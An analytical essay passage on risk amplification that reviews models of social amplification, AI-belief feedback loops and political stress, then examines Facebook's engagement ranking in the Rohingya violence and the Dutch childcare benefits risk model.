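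Some evidence supports the framework. An early test, also called *Social amplification of risk*, used a database of 128 hazard events. It concluded that social processes substantially shaped the events' social and economic impacts, and that the amplification varied systematically with the hazard's characteristics. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which a message's account of the risk from a controversial topic grew more alarming as people passed it along a chain. The experiment supports the first stage, but not the claim about second-round damage.

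The framework includes two of the five factors, political confrontation and social cohesion, and treats cohesion mainly as trust in the institutions that manage a risk. It does not include capability, robustness or depth of use as separate factors, and they matter only through the hazard they create.

Kasperson and colleagues call their work a "fledgling conceptual framework". In its loosest form, it fits almost any outcome, because a strong reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. To test it, researchers would have to rate hazards for novelty, drama and distrust before the public reacts. If events with high ratings caused no more secondary damage than other events with the same physical damage, that would be evidence against the framework.

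### Khan's Resonant Risk Model

Muhammad Sajid Khan (2026), in *Resonant Risk*, extends the framework to cyberattacks, deepfakes and AI errors. His model has four stages:

- *Signal origin*: something happens, or people hear a rumour that it has.
- *Channels*: news media, social media, officials and personal contacts strengthen or weaken the signal.
- *Public perception*: people form a view of how serious the danger is, which Khan calls the "resonance point".
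- *Ripples*: people, markets and governments act on that view.

AI affects public reaction mainly through the channels that carry information. Recommender systems, the software that chooses what each platform user sees, may favour emotional posts. Bots can make a story look popular, and synthetic images or voices can provide false evidence for it. Feedback loops can also form when officials change their message in response to public reaction, or when that reaction changes the danger itself, for example by prompting better defences.

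One of Khan's examples caused little harm. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on social media, and American share prices briefly fell. Local police quickly posted a denial, and confidence returned. The denial was easy to check because anyone nearby could see that the building was intact. A denial would probably work less well if people could not check it or did not trust the police.

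Khan then rates six cases:

| Case | Technical severity | Overall resonance |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds hack, 2020 | Very high | Moderate |
| Equifax data breach, 2017 | High | High |
| Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, 2021 | High | Very high |
| Fraud using a cloned executive's voice | Moderate | High |
| Invented citations in court filings, 2023 | Low to moderate | High |
| Fake screenshots of AI output, 2024 | Low | Moderate to high |

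The clearest contrast is between the SolarWinds attack and the voice fraud. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers entered American government agencies through a corrupted software update. The attack was extremely serious, but it was hard to understand and had no immediate effect on most people. In the voice fraud, criminals cloned an executive's voice and obtained a transfer from only one firm, but the story made people doubt whether they could trust a voice on the phone.

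These ratings are Khan's own judgement, which he describes as interpretive. He did not survey the public or measure sentiment on social media. His main conclusion, that severity does not determine resonance, also depends heavily on the SolarWinds case, because if it is removed from the table, resonance never falls as severity rises.

Case selection is a bigger problem. Khan chose only incidents that had already attracted measurable attention and had visible social consequences. This excluded serious incidents that nobody noticed, which would be the best evidence of attenuation.

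High resonance also does not necessarily mean great harm. After the voice fraud, companies adopted extra checks on callers' identities, which is a damping response. Khan gives his highest resonance rating to the Colonial Pipeline attack, which caused fuel shortages on the American East Coast, even though he credits government and media with calming the panic. The rating therefore measures how strongly people reacted, not whether the reaction helped.

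Khan's model covers one aspect of capability, the ability to produce convincing fakes, and one aspect of social cohesion, trust. It covers robustness through AI errors that start or worsen a scare, and depth of use only indirectly, through incidents that disrupt daily life. Khan mentions that perceptions can split along ideological lines but doesn't treat political confrontation as a separate cause.

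A fairer test would draw incidents at random from a register. One group of experts would rate each incident's severity without seeing the coverage, and another would measure the public reaction. If severity predicted the reaction well, Khan's central claim would be wrong.

### When AI systems learn from the beliefs they shape

False beliefs can also build up without any alarming event. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) model a loop in which AI systems influence what people believe and developers then retrain the systems on what people write. In this model, errors can grow even if nobody is malicious.

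The model tracks ē, the average error in people's beliefs, and q, the error in the AI's output. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when a belief matches the truth and grows with overconfidence. If the true chance of something is 50%, a belief of 60% has an error of about 0.02, and a belief of 90% has an error of about 0.37.

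Five parameters control how the errors change:

- α is how strongly social contact magnifies errors, as people repeat claims and platforms promote them.
- μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI.
- δ is the share of error that checking or forgetting removes in each round.
- κ is the share of the AI's error that a regulator filters out before it reaches people.
- γ is the weight that retraining gives to older data, leaving 1 − γ for current social content.

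The update rules are:

next ē = mē + bq

next q = γq + (1 − γ)ē

where m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ). Here m is the strength with which people pass errors to one another, and b is the strength with which the AI passes errors to people.

Errors die out if m + b is less than 1 and grow if it is more than 1. To see why, suppose people and the AI start with the same error. After one round, people's error is m + b times as large. The AI's error then moves towards theirs, because retraining averages the two. The value of γ affects how fast this happens, but not whether errors grow or die out.

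The following example uses invented numbers to compare two societies that differ only in how much error they remove by checking. In both, social contact multiplies errors by 1.5, AI supplies 20% of information, there is no filter, and γ is 0.5. People and the AI both start with an error of 10 on an arbitrary scale.

| Error removed per round | m | b | m + b | People's error after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 |
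|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.12 | 16.3 | 25.5 | 63.0 |

A regulator would have to filter out more than 75% of the AI's error to stabilise the society that checks less. The equations are an approximation that holds only while beliefs are close to the truth, so the growth in the bottom row cannot continue forever. The equations can show that correction is failing, but not how bad things eventually get.

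The condition undermines one of Bos and Bosi's main policy conclusions, that a society that would be stable without AI needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI. Under their equations, such a society needs no filtering. Being stable without AI means that α(1 − δ) is below 1, so m is less than 1 − μ and b is less than μ. Therefore, m + b is always less than 1.

Where filtering is necessary, less is needed as AI supplies more of the information. In the society that removes 20% of error, the required filter falls from 75% to 33% as AI's share of information rises from 20% to 30%, and no filter is needed above a 50% share. This happens because social contact magnifies the errors that people pass to one another, but not the AI's errors when they first arrive. Replacing information from other people with information from AI therefore makes the system more stable, though most readers would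 probably not take this from the paper.

In an extension of the model, people choose how much effort to put into checking, and AI can still destabilise a healthy society by leading them to check less. Bos and Bosi assume that people check less as AI content becomes more common and less accurate, and check more when their neighbours do. The society in the top row would be stable without AI, since 0.6 × 1.5 is 0.9. If relying on AI made people check half as much, the society would move to the bottom row.

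If people in the network listen mostly to others like themselves, errors last longer, but the threshold stays the same. If a few platforms or accounts receive most of the attention, filtering the AI errors that reach them does more good than spreading the same effort evenly across the network.

The model represents depth of use through μ and robustness through the AI's error. It represents social cohesion only through who listens to whom. It leaves out capability, political confrontation and, apart from the regulator's filter, institutions that repair harm. Bos and Bosi don't estimate the parameters from data.

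The retraining rule is the easiest part to test. Under it, the AI can become more accurate only when the public is more accurate than the AI. If models kept improving on subjects where they were already more accurate than the public, that would be evidence against the rule. This is probably already happening in mathematics, because developers can train models on answers that a computer has checked.

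### The political stress index

The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed the political stress index to study revolutions in early modern states, and Peter Turchin, on whose theory Bales draws, later adapted it to the contemporary United States. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, compare revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds slowly enough to measure, but the event that finally releases it may be impossible to predict. The index, Ψ, measures only the pressure:

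Ψ = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Each term is itself a product:

- *Mass mobilisation potential* is (1/w) × (urban share of the population) × (share aged 20 to 29). The relative wage, w, is a worker's wage divided by GDP per person. Turchin (2013), in *Social Pressures toward Instability*, includes young adults because a sudden increase in their numbers tends to depress their wages and job prospects, and because they are more open to radical ideas.
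- *Elite mobilisation potential* is (1/ε) × (number of elites ÷ number of government posts), where ε is the average elite income divided by GDP per person. It rises when too many people compete for wealth and office.
- *State fiscal distress* is (national debt ÷ GDP) × (share of people who distrust the government).

Because the index multiplies its three terms, it rises much more than their average when pressures increase together. If all three terms start at 1 and each rises by half, the index reaches about 3.4, while the average is 1.5. But a fall in one term can hide a rise in another. If mass mobilisation potential rises by half and fiscal distress falls by a third, the index doesn't change. *Squeezed from the top*, a study of the unrest in Chile in 2019, found that these two terms had moved in opposite directions from the late 1980s until the early 2010s.

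Another problem is that the index multiplies its components, so a government with no debt would score zero for political stress, however poor and angry its citizens were.

In 2010, Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, even though riots and demonstrations had been declining for decades. Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of protests up to 2018. In the United States, both riots and anti-government demonstrations became about ten times as frequent after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. They concluded that the forecast was accurate.

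That is a success, but it is weaker evidence for the index than it seems. Turchin was assessing his own forecast. He and Korotayev also describe a separate 50-year cycle of American violence, outside their model, that was due to peak around 2020, so someone who only counted the years would have made a similar prediction. Unrest also rose at about the same time in France, Italy and Spain, for which they had no full model. A shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis, could explain this without the index.

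Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, makes a more fundamental criticism, that Turchin and Korotayev calculated the number of elites and their incomes from the relative wage instead of measuring them directly. Their calculated elite income peaked around 1987 and then fell steeply. Georgescu used census data, counting households with incomes above $150,000 as elites and measuring the top fifth's share of income. On her measure, elite income rose steadily. With these figures, the index stayed flat instead of climbing after 2010.

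Georgescu's result also depends on her own choices, since she defines the elite very broadly, as the top fifth of households. But a second version, based on law students and law graduates' salaries, was also mostly flat from 2006, when the series begins. She also found that relative wages, debt, the share of young adults and distrust together explained only about 18% of the variation in American demonstrations.

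Georgescu's work also loosely connects the theory to AI. Turchin blames falling relative wages largely on an oversupply of workers. Georgescu cites estimates that automation explained 63% of the variation in wages across 500 demographic groups between 1980 and 2016, compared with about 11% for labour supply. That automation was mostly ordinary computers and machines, but she expects progress in AI to bring more automation. In the index, anything that lowers relative wages raises political stress.

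Few researchers have tried to settle the dispute. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of work that applies mathematical models to history, found 35 publications centred on the theory. Only two were designed to test it. Turchin and Korotayev assessed the theory favourably, and Georgescu assessed it unfavourably.

The political stress index includes trust in government, which is one part of social cohesion, and competition among elites, which is one part of political confrontation. It leaves out AI capability, robustness and depth of use, as well as ordinary people's dislike of the other political side. A good test would compare several countries using measured elite numbers and incomes. If unrest in the 2010s rose just as much where the index was flat as where it climbed, the index would not explain the unrest. The review lists a reconstruction of the index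 for France from 1950 to 2023, which makes this comparison easier.

Even a reliable index would not show why some unrest stays small. In *Linking “Micro” to “Macro” Models of State Breakdown to Improve Methods*, Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone list among the unsolved problems of political forecasting the difficulty of telling whether protests or riots that have begun will grow into a revolution or die down.

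## Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in northern Rakhine State, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Facebook was by then the main way people in Myanmar used the internet, and many posts called the Rohingya animals, invaders or terrorists. The AI involved was simple by today's standards. Some programs decided which posts each user saw first, and others looked for posts to remove.

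Hostility toward the Rohingya was much older than Facebook. The army drove out roughly 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and another 250,000 in 1991 and 1992. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes how the state restricted the Rohingya's movement and their access to hospitals, schools and jobs, a system Amnesty classes as apartheid. From 2012, when hardly anyone in the country was online, violence between Buddhist and Muslim civilians in Rakhine destroyed thousands of homes. By 2017 about 127,000 people, mainly Rohingya, lived in camps and settlements that they could not leave without permission.

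### How Facebook became the internet

Myanmar's generals censored all publications from 1962 to 2011. A nominally civilian government then opened the telecoms market. Amnesty International cites estimates that mobile penetration rose from 2% in 2011 to 93% in 2017, and internet penetration from 0.23% to 26%. Facebook had hundreds of thousands of users in the country in 2014 and about 10 million in 2016. By 2018 it had 20 million in a population of 50 million, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

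Facebook was also hard to do without. Smartphones generally came with the app installed, and shop owners often set up profiles for their customers. In July 2016 Facebook and a state telecoms agency launched two services that let people use basic versions of the site without paying for data, so poor users who left Facebook had to pay for data to use most other sites. People used Facebook to read news, trade and search, and the government made official announcements there. After five decades of censorship, few people had much practice at judging online information, and a site full of posts from friends and family seemed trustworthy.

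Even so, the 2017 figure implies that roughly three-quarters of the population was not online. Rumours on Facebook could reach those people only through someone else.

### How engagement ranking works

A recommender system has to choose from far more posts than anyone could read. Facebook sells advertising, so it earns more when people stay longer, and its software favours posts that people are likely to react to. This is *engagement ranking*. In outline, it works like this:

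1. The software collects the posts that a user could see, from friends, groups and pages.
2. It estimates, from past behaviour, the chance that the user will like, comment on or share each post.
3. It multiplies each chance by a weight for that kind of reaction, and adds up the results.
4. It shows the posts with the highest scores first, records what the user does, and uses this to improve its next estimates.

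The following example compares two Facebook posts, a recipe and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. Both come from an illustration by the judges Nelson and Berzon (2026) in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, a US appeals ruling on a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees. The numbers are invented. A like has a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a share 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
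|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 4% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.085 |
| Conspiracy story | 3% | 3% | 2% | 0.38 |

The conspiracy story scores more than four times as high, although fewer people like it. The software can score both posts without understanding them, and it counts a furious comment the same as an approving one.

A post's position in the feed affects how far it travels. Suppose 1,000 people see the conspiracy story and 2% of them share it. If each share reaches 30 friends, every viewer brings in 0.6 new viewers on average, and the story dies out after about 2,500 views. If better placement means each share reaches 60 friends, every viewer brings in 1.2, and the total passes 32,000 views after ten rounds of sharing. Doubling the reach of each share multiplies the audience by about 13. The recipe would barely spread in either case. The loop gain calculation is the same, with harm in place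 of views.

Engagement ranking can also cause a measure against hate speech to help spread it. Facebook supported Panzagar ("flower speech"), a local campaign against hate speech, by releasing stickers that users could post under hateful content. An activist who helped promote the campaign told Amnesty International that the ranking software counted the stickers as signs that people were enjoying a post, and so showed it to more people. This is only one person's account, but it describes what one would expect from a system that counts reactions without distinguishing approval from criticism.

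Documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen suggest that people inside Facebook recognised the general problem. One from August 2019, two years after the campaign in Rakhine, refers to hate speech, divisive political speech and misinformation around the world. It describes the mechanics of the company's products, including optimising for engagement, as "a significant part of why these types of speech flourish".

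### Why moderation failed in Burmese

Before a platform can remove a hateful post, someone must report it or software must detect it, and then a person who can read it must usually review it. In Myanmar, reporting, detection and review were all weak.

Facebook had no Burmese interface until 2015. The refugees' lawsuit alleges that even after that, people could report posts only through an English interface. Many Rohingya tried to report posts, but the company repeatedly failed to enforce its own rules. In mid-2014, Facebook had a single Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. It has never disclosed how many it had in 2017, though it said it hired dozens more in 2018.

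The way phones stored Burmese text also made automatic detection harder. Computers store each character as a number, and the international standard, Unicode, fixes which number stands for which character. Most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font that assigned many of those numbers to different Burmese characters, so the same word could be stored as two different sequences. Zawgyi also let people type the characters of a word in several orders that looked identical on the screen. Much of this text would be gibberish to software trained on Unicode, and converting it required first guessing which system the writer had used.

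This was a failure of technical robustness, because the tools worked much worse on text unlike the text they were designed for. Of the hate speech that Facebook acted on in Myanmar in late 2017, its systems found only 13% before users reported it. The share was 63% by the third quarter of 2018, when the company acted on about 64,000 pieces of content there, according to Facebook (2018). These percentages leave out the hate speech that nobody found. An internal document from July 2019 estimated that the company acted on about 2% of the hate speech on its platform, though that figure was not specific to Myanmar.

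Facebook had plenty of warning. Local activists contacted the company repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, and some travelled to its California headquarters to say that it risked contributing to genocide. In July 2014, a viral post falsely blamed two Muslim men in Mandalay for the rape of a Buddhist girl, and deadly riots followed. The authorities temporarily blocked Facebook but also imposed a curfew, so it is hard to tell how much the block helped.

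### The army's campaign, on the ground and online

In October 2016 a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked security posts, and about 87,000 Rohingya fled the Myanmar army's response. After the group attacked again on 25 August 2017, soldiers swept through northern Rakhine, killing and raping civilians and burning their villages, sometimes with the help of local vigilantes. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the 2026 judgment of the International Court of Justice, reports that the court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths and found that about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed.

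The army was running a campaign on Facebook as well. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) devotes eight of its 646 paragraphs to a "Facebook military network". *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) explains that this network consisted of 43 pages that the military ran or had links to. The commander-in-chief's office alone had about 2.9 million followers. Between July and December 2017, 36 of the pages published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech, or about eleven per page per week.

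Some of the military's pages posed as independent news or entertainment outlets, so readers could not tell that the army was behind them. A New York Times investigation in October 2018, summarised by Transcend, found that the military had used Facebook for years to spread hate propaganda and false news.

People who distrusted the army got much the same message from the civilian politicians they had elected to replace the army in government. In November 2016 a state newspaper ran an opinion piece calling the Rohingya "human fleas". After the August 2017 attacks, the official Facebook page of the civilian leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, regularly posted graphic photographs of villagers allegedly killed by "extremist Bengali terrorists", where "Bengali" is a slur that implies the Rohingya are foreigners.

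### What the inquiries found

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar compiled hundreds of accounts of crimes and also examined Facebook posts. Its chairman said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's report later that year used more cautious language, calling the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate, as Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) recounts. According to Euronews (2018), the mission concluded that the civilian government had also contributed to the atrocities, partly by allowing hate speech to thrive.

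One post called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the mission. Users shared it more than 1,000 times, and some commenters called for him to be killed. The investigators reported the post repeatedly and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective". This is good evidence that moderation failed, but the mission did not try to measure how much violence resulted. It recommended an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real-world violence.

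Facebook commissioned its own study, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), from the consultancy BSR, which worked on it from May to September 2018 and kept editorial control. BSR's commentary, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), emphasised low digital literacy, the absence of the rule of law, and a minority of users who were trying to incite violence offline. These points are true, but they are mostly about Myanmar rather than Facebook's software. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the report "anodyne" and argued that the press had mistaken it for an admission of guilt, perhaps because of the note that Facebook published with it. Facebook did admit that year that it had not been "doing enough" to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

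Amnesty International reached the strongest conclusion, that the company's algorithms "proactively amplified" anti-Rohingya content and that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses. Its researchers interviewed ten Rohingya activists and refugees and twelve other people, including former employees, and analysed the leaked documents. The interviews are good evidence for its account of the ignored warnings. The evidence that the algorithms amplified this content is less direct, because the internal studies Amnesty quotes describe recommendation systems and extremism in general. They do not compare what people in Myanmar saw with what they would have seen in an unranked feed.

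The organisation asked Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, what it had done before 2017. Meta replied that it could not answer because of ongoing litigation, but said that its investments in Myanmar since then "have been significant". It had also rejected a request from refugees for $1 million to fund education in the camps, saying that it does not directly engage in philanthropy.

### The court cases

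On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. It was the first time the court had found a state responsible for the crime, according to *World court finds Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya population* (van den Berg and Deutsch, 2026). The dissenting judges had no doubt that the army had committed serious abuses, but thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain them.

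The court treated the online campaign as part of the evidence of genocidal intent, and found that the campaign and discriminatory laws had together created an atmosphere "conducive to the violence". But it voted fourteen to one to reject the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide. The judges were not satisfied that the posts were made with the specific intent to destroy the group, or that they directly called for genocide.

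These findings are weaker evidence of Facebook's effect than they might appear, because posts can be strong evidence of what an army wants even if they never change anyone's mind. The court also had no jurisdiction over companies, so it did not rule on Meta's conduct.

The refugees' American lawsuit, which sought at least $150 billion, was dismissed before any court tested its allegations about ranking. The lower court ruled that it was filed too late, and in April 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users post, and the court held that choosing which posts to show people is publishing. Judges Nelson and Berzon wrote separately that earlier rulings had stretched this protection too far, and the third judge joined Berzon's opinion.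 The plaintiffs asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

A similar lawsuit in Kenya concerns Ethiopia's civil war. A man whose father was murdered in 2021 alleges that Facebook promoted posts calling for the killing. Karmi (2026) reported in *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world* that the man sued in 2022 and that no court had heard the case by August 2026.

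### What the army, the platform and the ranking each contributed

The army would probably have expelled a large number of Rohingya without Facebook. It had done so twice before, and the 2017 operation was highly organised. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) reports the court's finding that troops destroyed Rohingya villages but left non-Rohingya areas in the same places untouched, and that the state then organised the resettlement of other communities on the land. Such an operation depends on orders and planning. The generals were also writing the propaganda, so Facebook's ranking is unlikely to have persuaded them of anything.

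Facebook could have had more influence on everyone else. Civilians joined the attacks, and the court found that Myanmar did nothing to hold them back. Years of hateful posts may have made more people willing to take part and the wider public more willing to accept the army's actions. Both effects are plausible, but their size is unknown.

A mass medium can have such effects without any AI. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott studied the 1994 genocide in Rwanda by comparing villages that received a radio station's hate propaganda with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10% of the violence to the broadcasts. Facebook gave Myanmar's army a similar way to spread propaganda. It was also free and trusted, and it let the army hide its identity, for example by posing as a celebrity's fan page. State newspapers carried the same message but could not easily disguise its source.

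The count of 10,000 hateful posts cannot provide an estimate of this kind for Myanmar, because it doesn't compare people who saw more of the posts with people who saw fewer. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz made such a comparison in Germany. They found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted attacks on refugees more strongly in towns where people used social media more, and they used internet and Facebook outages to test whether the link was causal. A researcher could try something similar in Myanmar by comparing townships that got mobile coverage at different times, but this would work only for violence by civilians, because the army chose its targets by who lived there.

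How much ranking contributed is the least certain of the three. The 2.9 million people who followed the commander-in-chief's office had chosen to follow it, and many would have seen its posts even in a purely chronological feed. Ranking probably mattered more for rumours that spread from friend to friend, where a modest boost could make a large difference, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Experiments that randomly changed people's feeds do not settle this, because none took place in a country on the brink of mass violence. Meta's records of how each viewer came to see a post would be much more informative.

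There is some evidence that Facebook and the existing persecution made each other worse, as coupled amplification requires. Facebook used engagement ranking worldwide, without comparable violence in most countries. Persecution without Facebook led to the expulsions of 1978 and 1991–92. If the two effects had only added together, the 2017 expulsion should have been about as large as those, but it was around three times the size. This comparison is only weak evidence of amplification, because the Rohingya population had also grown and the armed group's attacks gave the army a justification for a much larger operation.

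Conditions since 2017 also suggest that online hatred alone is not enough to cause mass violence. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) reports that hate speech like that of 2017 is surging in other Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees live, while platforms have cut back on moderation. By November 2026, this hate speech had not led to violence on anything like the scale seen in Myanmar. A major difference is that no army in those countries was carrying out a campaign to expel the Rohingya.

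Facebook could also have limited its part in the campaign without better AI. In 2018 it banned the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and in August and October of that year it removed other accounts and pages linked to the military. It didn't need software that could read Burmese to find a page with the general's name on it, and it could have removed that page before the killing started. The army would very likely have gone ahead anyway, but with a much smaller audience for its propaganda.

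## Two government algorithms: Dutch childcare benefits and English exam grades

Facebook took years to act on warnings from Myanmar. Slow correction also caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Netherlands has independent courts and a free press, and its government ran the software itself. The Dutch state was still compensating parents in 2026, whereas England withdrew its algorithm's exam grades after four days.

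### A benefit with no room for mistakes

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim a benefit for part of the cost of registered childcare. The benefit covers a third of the cost for the richest families and up to 96% for the poorest, who therefore depend on it most. The state pays in advance and settles the final amount afterwards. About 583,000 households receive the benefit.

In 2004, while the government was drafting the law behind the benefits system, its legal advisers at the Council of State recommended a hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused. Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of a committee of the Dutch lower house, summarises the reasoning as being that the benefits agency had to work like a machine and exceptions would be sand in the gears.

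The agency, then part of the tax authority, applied the law very harshly. Under this "all or nothing" approach, officials could set a parent's benefit for the whole year to zero if the parent had not paid their full share of the costs or had left a signature off the contract.

Suppose a couple's childcare cost €12,000 in a year and the state paid 90% of it, or €10,800. The couple should have paid the other €1,200 but paid only €700. Under a proportionate rule, the state would base the benefit on the €11,500 the childcare provider received, cut it to €10,350 and reclaim €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the state reclaimed the full €10,800.

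Officials could also attribute the debt to "intent or gross negligence", which barred the couple from a payment plan based on what they could afford. They then had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments of €450. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that officials applied this label by default to supposed fraudsters who owed more than €3,000, so an order to repay a full year's benefit could be enough to trigger it.

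People who failed to pay could lose their cars or homes. Some families went bankrupt or broke up. Van Nispen described one mother who received a demand for €125,000 when he presented the findings of a second parliamentary inquiry (*Speech Michiel van Nispen*, 2024).

### How the model chose whom to check

On 21 April 2013 a television programme reported that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, then collected benefits in their names. The benefits agency was already planning a risk model with the consultancy Deloitte. Four days after the broadcast, its managers decided to speed up the work, and staff finished, tested and launched the model over one long weekend. The inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024) found that nobody had assessed the model's effect on privacy or tested statistically whether its indicators were useful.

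The *risk-classification model* was a simple form of machine learning. The Dutch data protection authority explained how it worked in a 2020 report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*:

1. Staff trained the model on past applications that they had classed as correct or incorrect.
2. Training produced a scorecard, which gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider.
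3. Every month the software scored all new applications and changes against this card and turned each total into a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. It sent the riskiest applications to staff. In principle these were all those above 0.8, topped up with the highest scores below that.
5. A member of staff checked each one by hand, without knowing which indicators had produced the score.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer added 8 points and the other subtracted 1. The agency's director told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score by itself. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

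Citizenship was a poor indicator because foreigners who live in the Netherlands lawfully can claim the benefit, and none of the indicators covered lawful residence. The regulator found the use of citizenship discriminatory. It could confirm the practice only from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax authority said it began in 2013. The indicator was then dropped because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had objected.

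Removing it did not remove the bias. Another indicator was the age of the applicant's citizen service number. The number shows the year the state issued it, so a mismatch with the year of birth suggests that the person immigrated.

Training on past checks could also have made the bias worse over time. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each contain 100 errors. If officials check 400 people in the first group and 100 in the second, they will find about 40 errors in the first and 10 in the second. A model that treats unchecked applications as correct would then rate the first group as four times as risky, and officials would check that group even more. The 2024 inquiry concluded that the agency had repeatedly selected the same kinds of people, namely those with foreign backgrounds, those with low incomes and single parents. The inquiry could not measure the effect because the finance ministry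 did not supply the model or the results of its runs.

### What the model did and what officials did

A high score led to a check but did not itself cancel anyone's benefit. The best evidence on what followed is the benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), which two outside professors validated. Between April 2013 and November 2019, the model selected about 26,000 applications for childcare benefit and 67,000 for rent benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases.

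Sources disagree about whether payments continued during a check. Amnesty International states that selection for a check immediately suspended them. The agency says this was true only of new applications, and that people who had reported a change kept receiving their old amount until the check ended.

The model selected more than 80,000 people, and the state later recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal. The state has recognised well over 35,000 parents in all, so the model never selected most of the victims. The harm also began before the model was in use, with the first large repayment demands between 2008 and 2010.

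The agency also compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks. For childcare, the other check was an older rule called "high benefit, high risk", which selected anyone receiving more than €20,000 a year. Leaving aside files chosen because they belonged to known victims, 146 of 500 people selected by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 selected by the older rule. Officials treated the two groups about equally harshly, but more often marked the model's group for a manual check of every later change.

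This is fairly strong evidence that officials did not punish people more because a computer had picked them. It does not show that the model was sound, because the study did not test whether the model had picked the right people. The older rule is also a poor standard for judging fairness. The poorest families receive the largest benefits, so the rule mostly selected them. In the group at the top of the rule's ranking, 82% had household incomes below €20,000, compared with 7% of other recipients.

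The model influenced who faced a check, while the law and the officials determined how much a mistake would cost. The average loss from a mistake is the chance of a check multiplied by that cost. Suppose that 1% of parents who make the €450 mistake face a check, and that a biased model raises this to 4% for one group. The table shows the average loss per parent who makes the mistake.

| Chance of a check | Proportionate repayment | Full repayment |
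|---|---|---|
| 1% | €4.50 | €108 |
| 4% | €18 | €432 |

The bias alone adds €13.50 and the harsh rule alone adds €103.50, but together they add €427.50. This is coupled amplification, and in this example the rule does much more harm than the bias. A biased model under a proportionate rule would still have been unjust, but would not have ruined anyone.

Officials also discriminated without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A team set up to pursue organised fraud stopped benefits for whole groups of parents who used a suspect childcare agency, sometimes before investigating any of them. The tax authority also had a financial motive, because from 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it cut undue benefit payments by the same amount every year.

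The roles of the model and the officials overlapped somewhat. Staff added risk scores to the tips they received about possible fraud, so a high score could make a weak tip look stronger. How often this changed a decision is unknown. Even Amnesty, which focuses on the model and calls its use racial profiling, describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

### Ten years of warnings

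Staff noticed problems early. An internal memo from August 2009 reported little sign of structural fraud and described employees who could tell something was wrong but were not allowed to depart from their instructions. In August 2013 civil servants told the social affairs minister that full repayment seemed a very severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules. Deloitte noted in 2016 that the agency was not retraining the model regularly and did not properly understand its scores. In 2016 and 2017 four public advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble.

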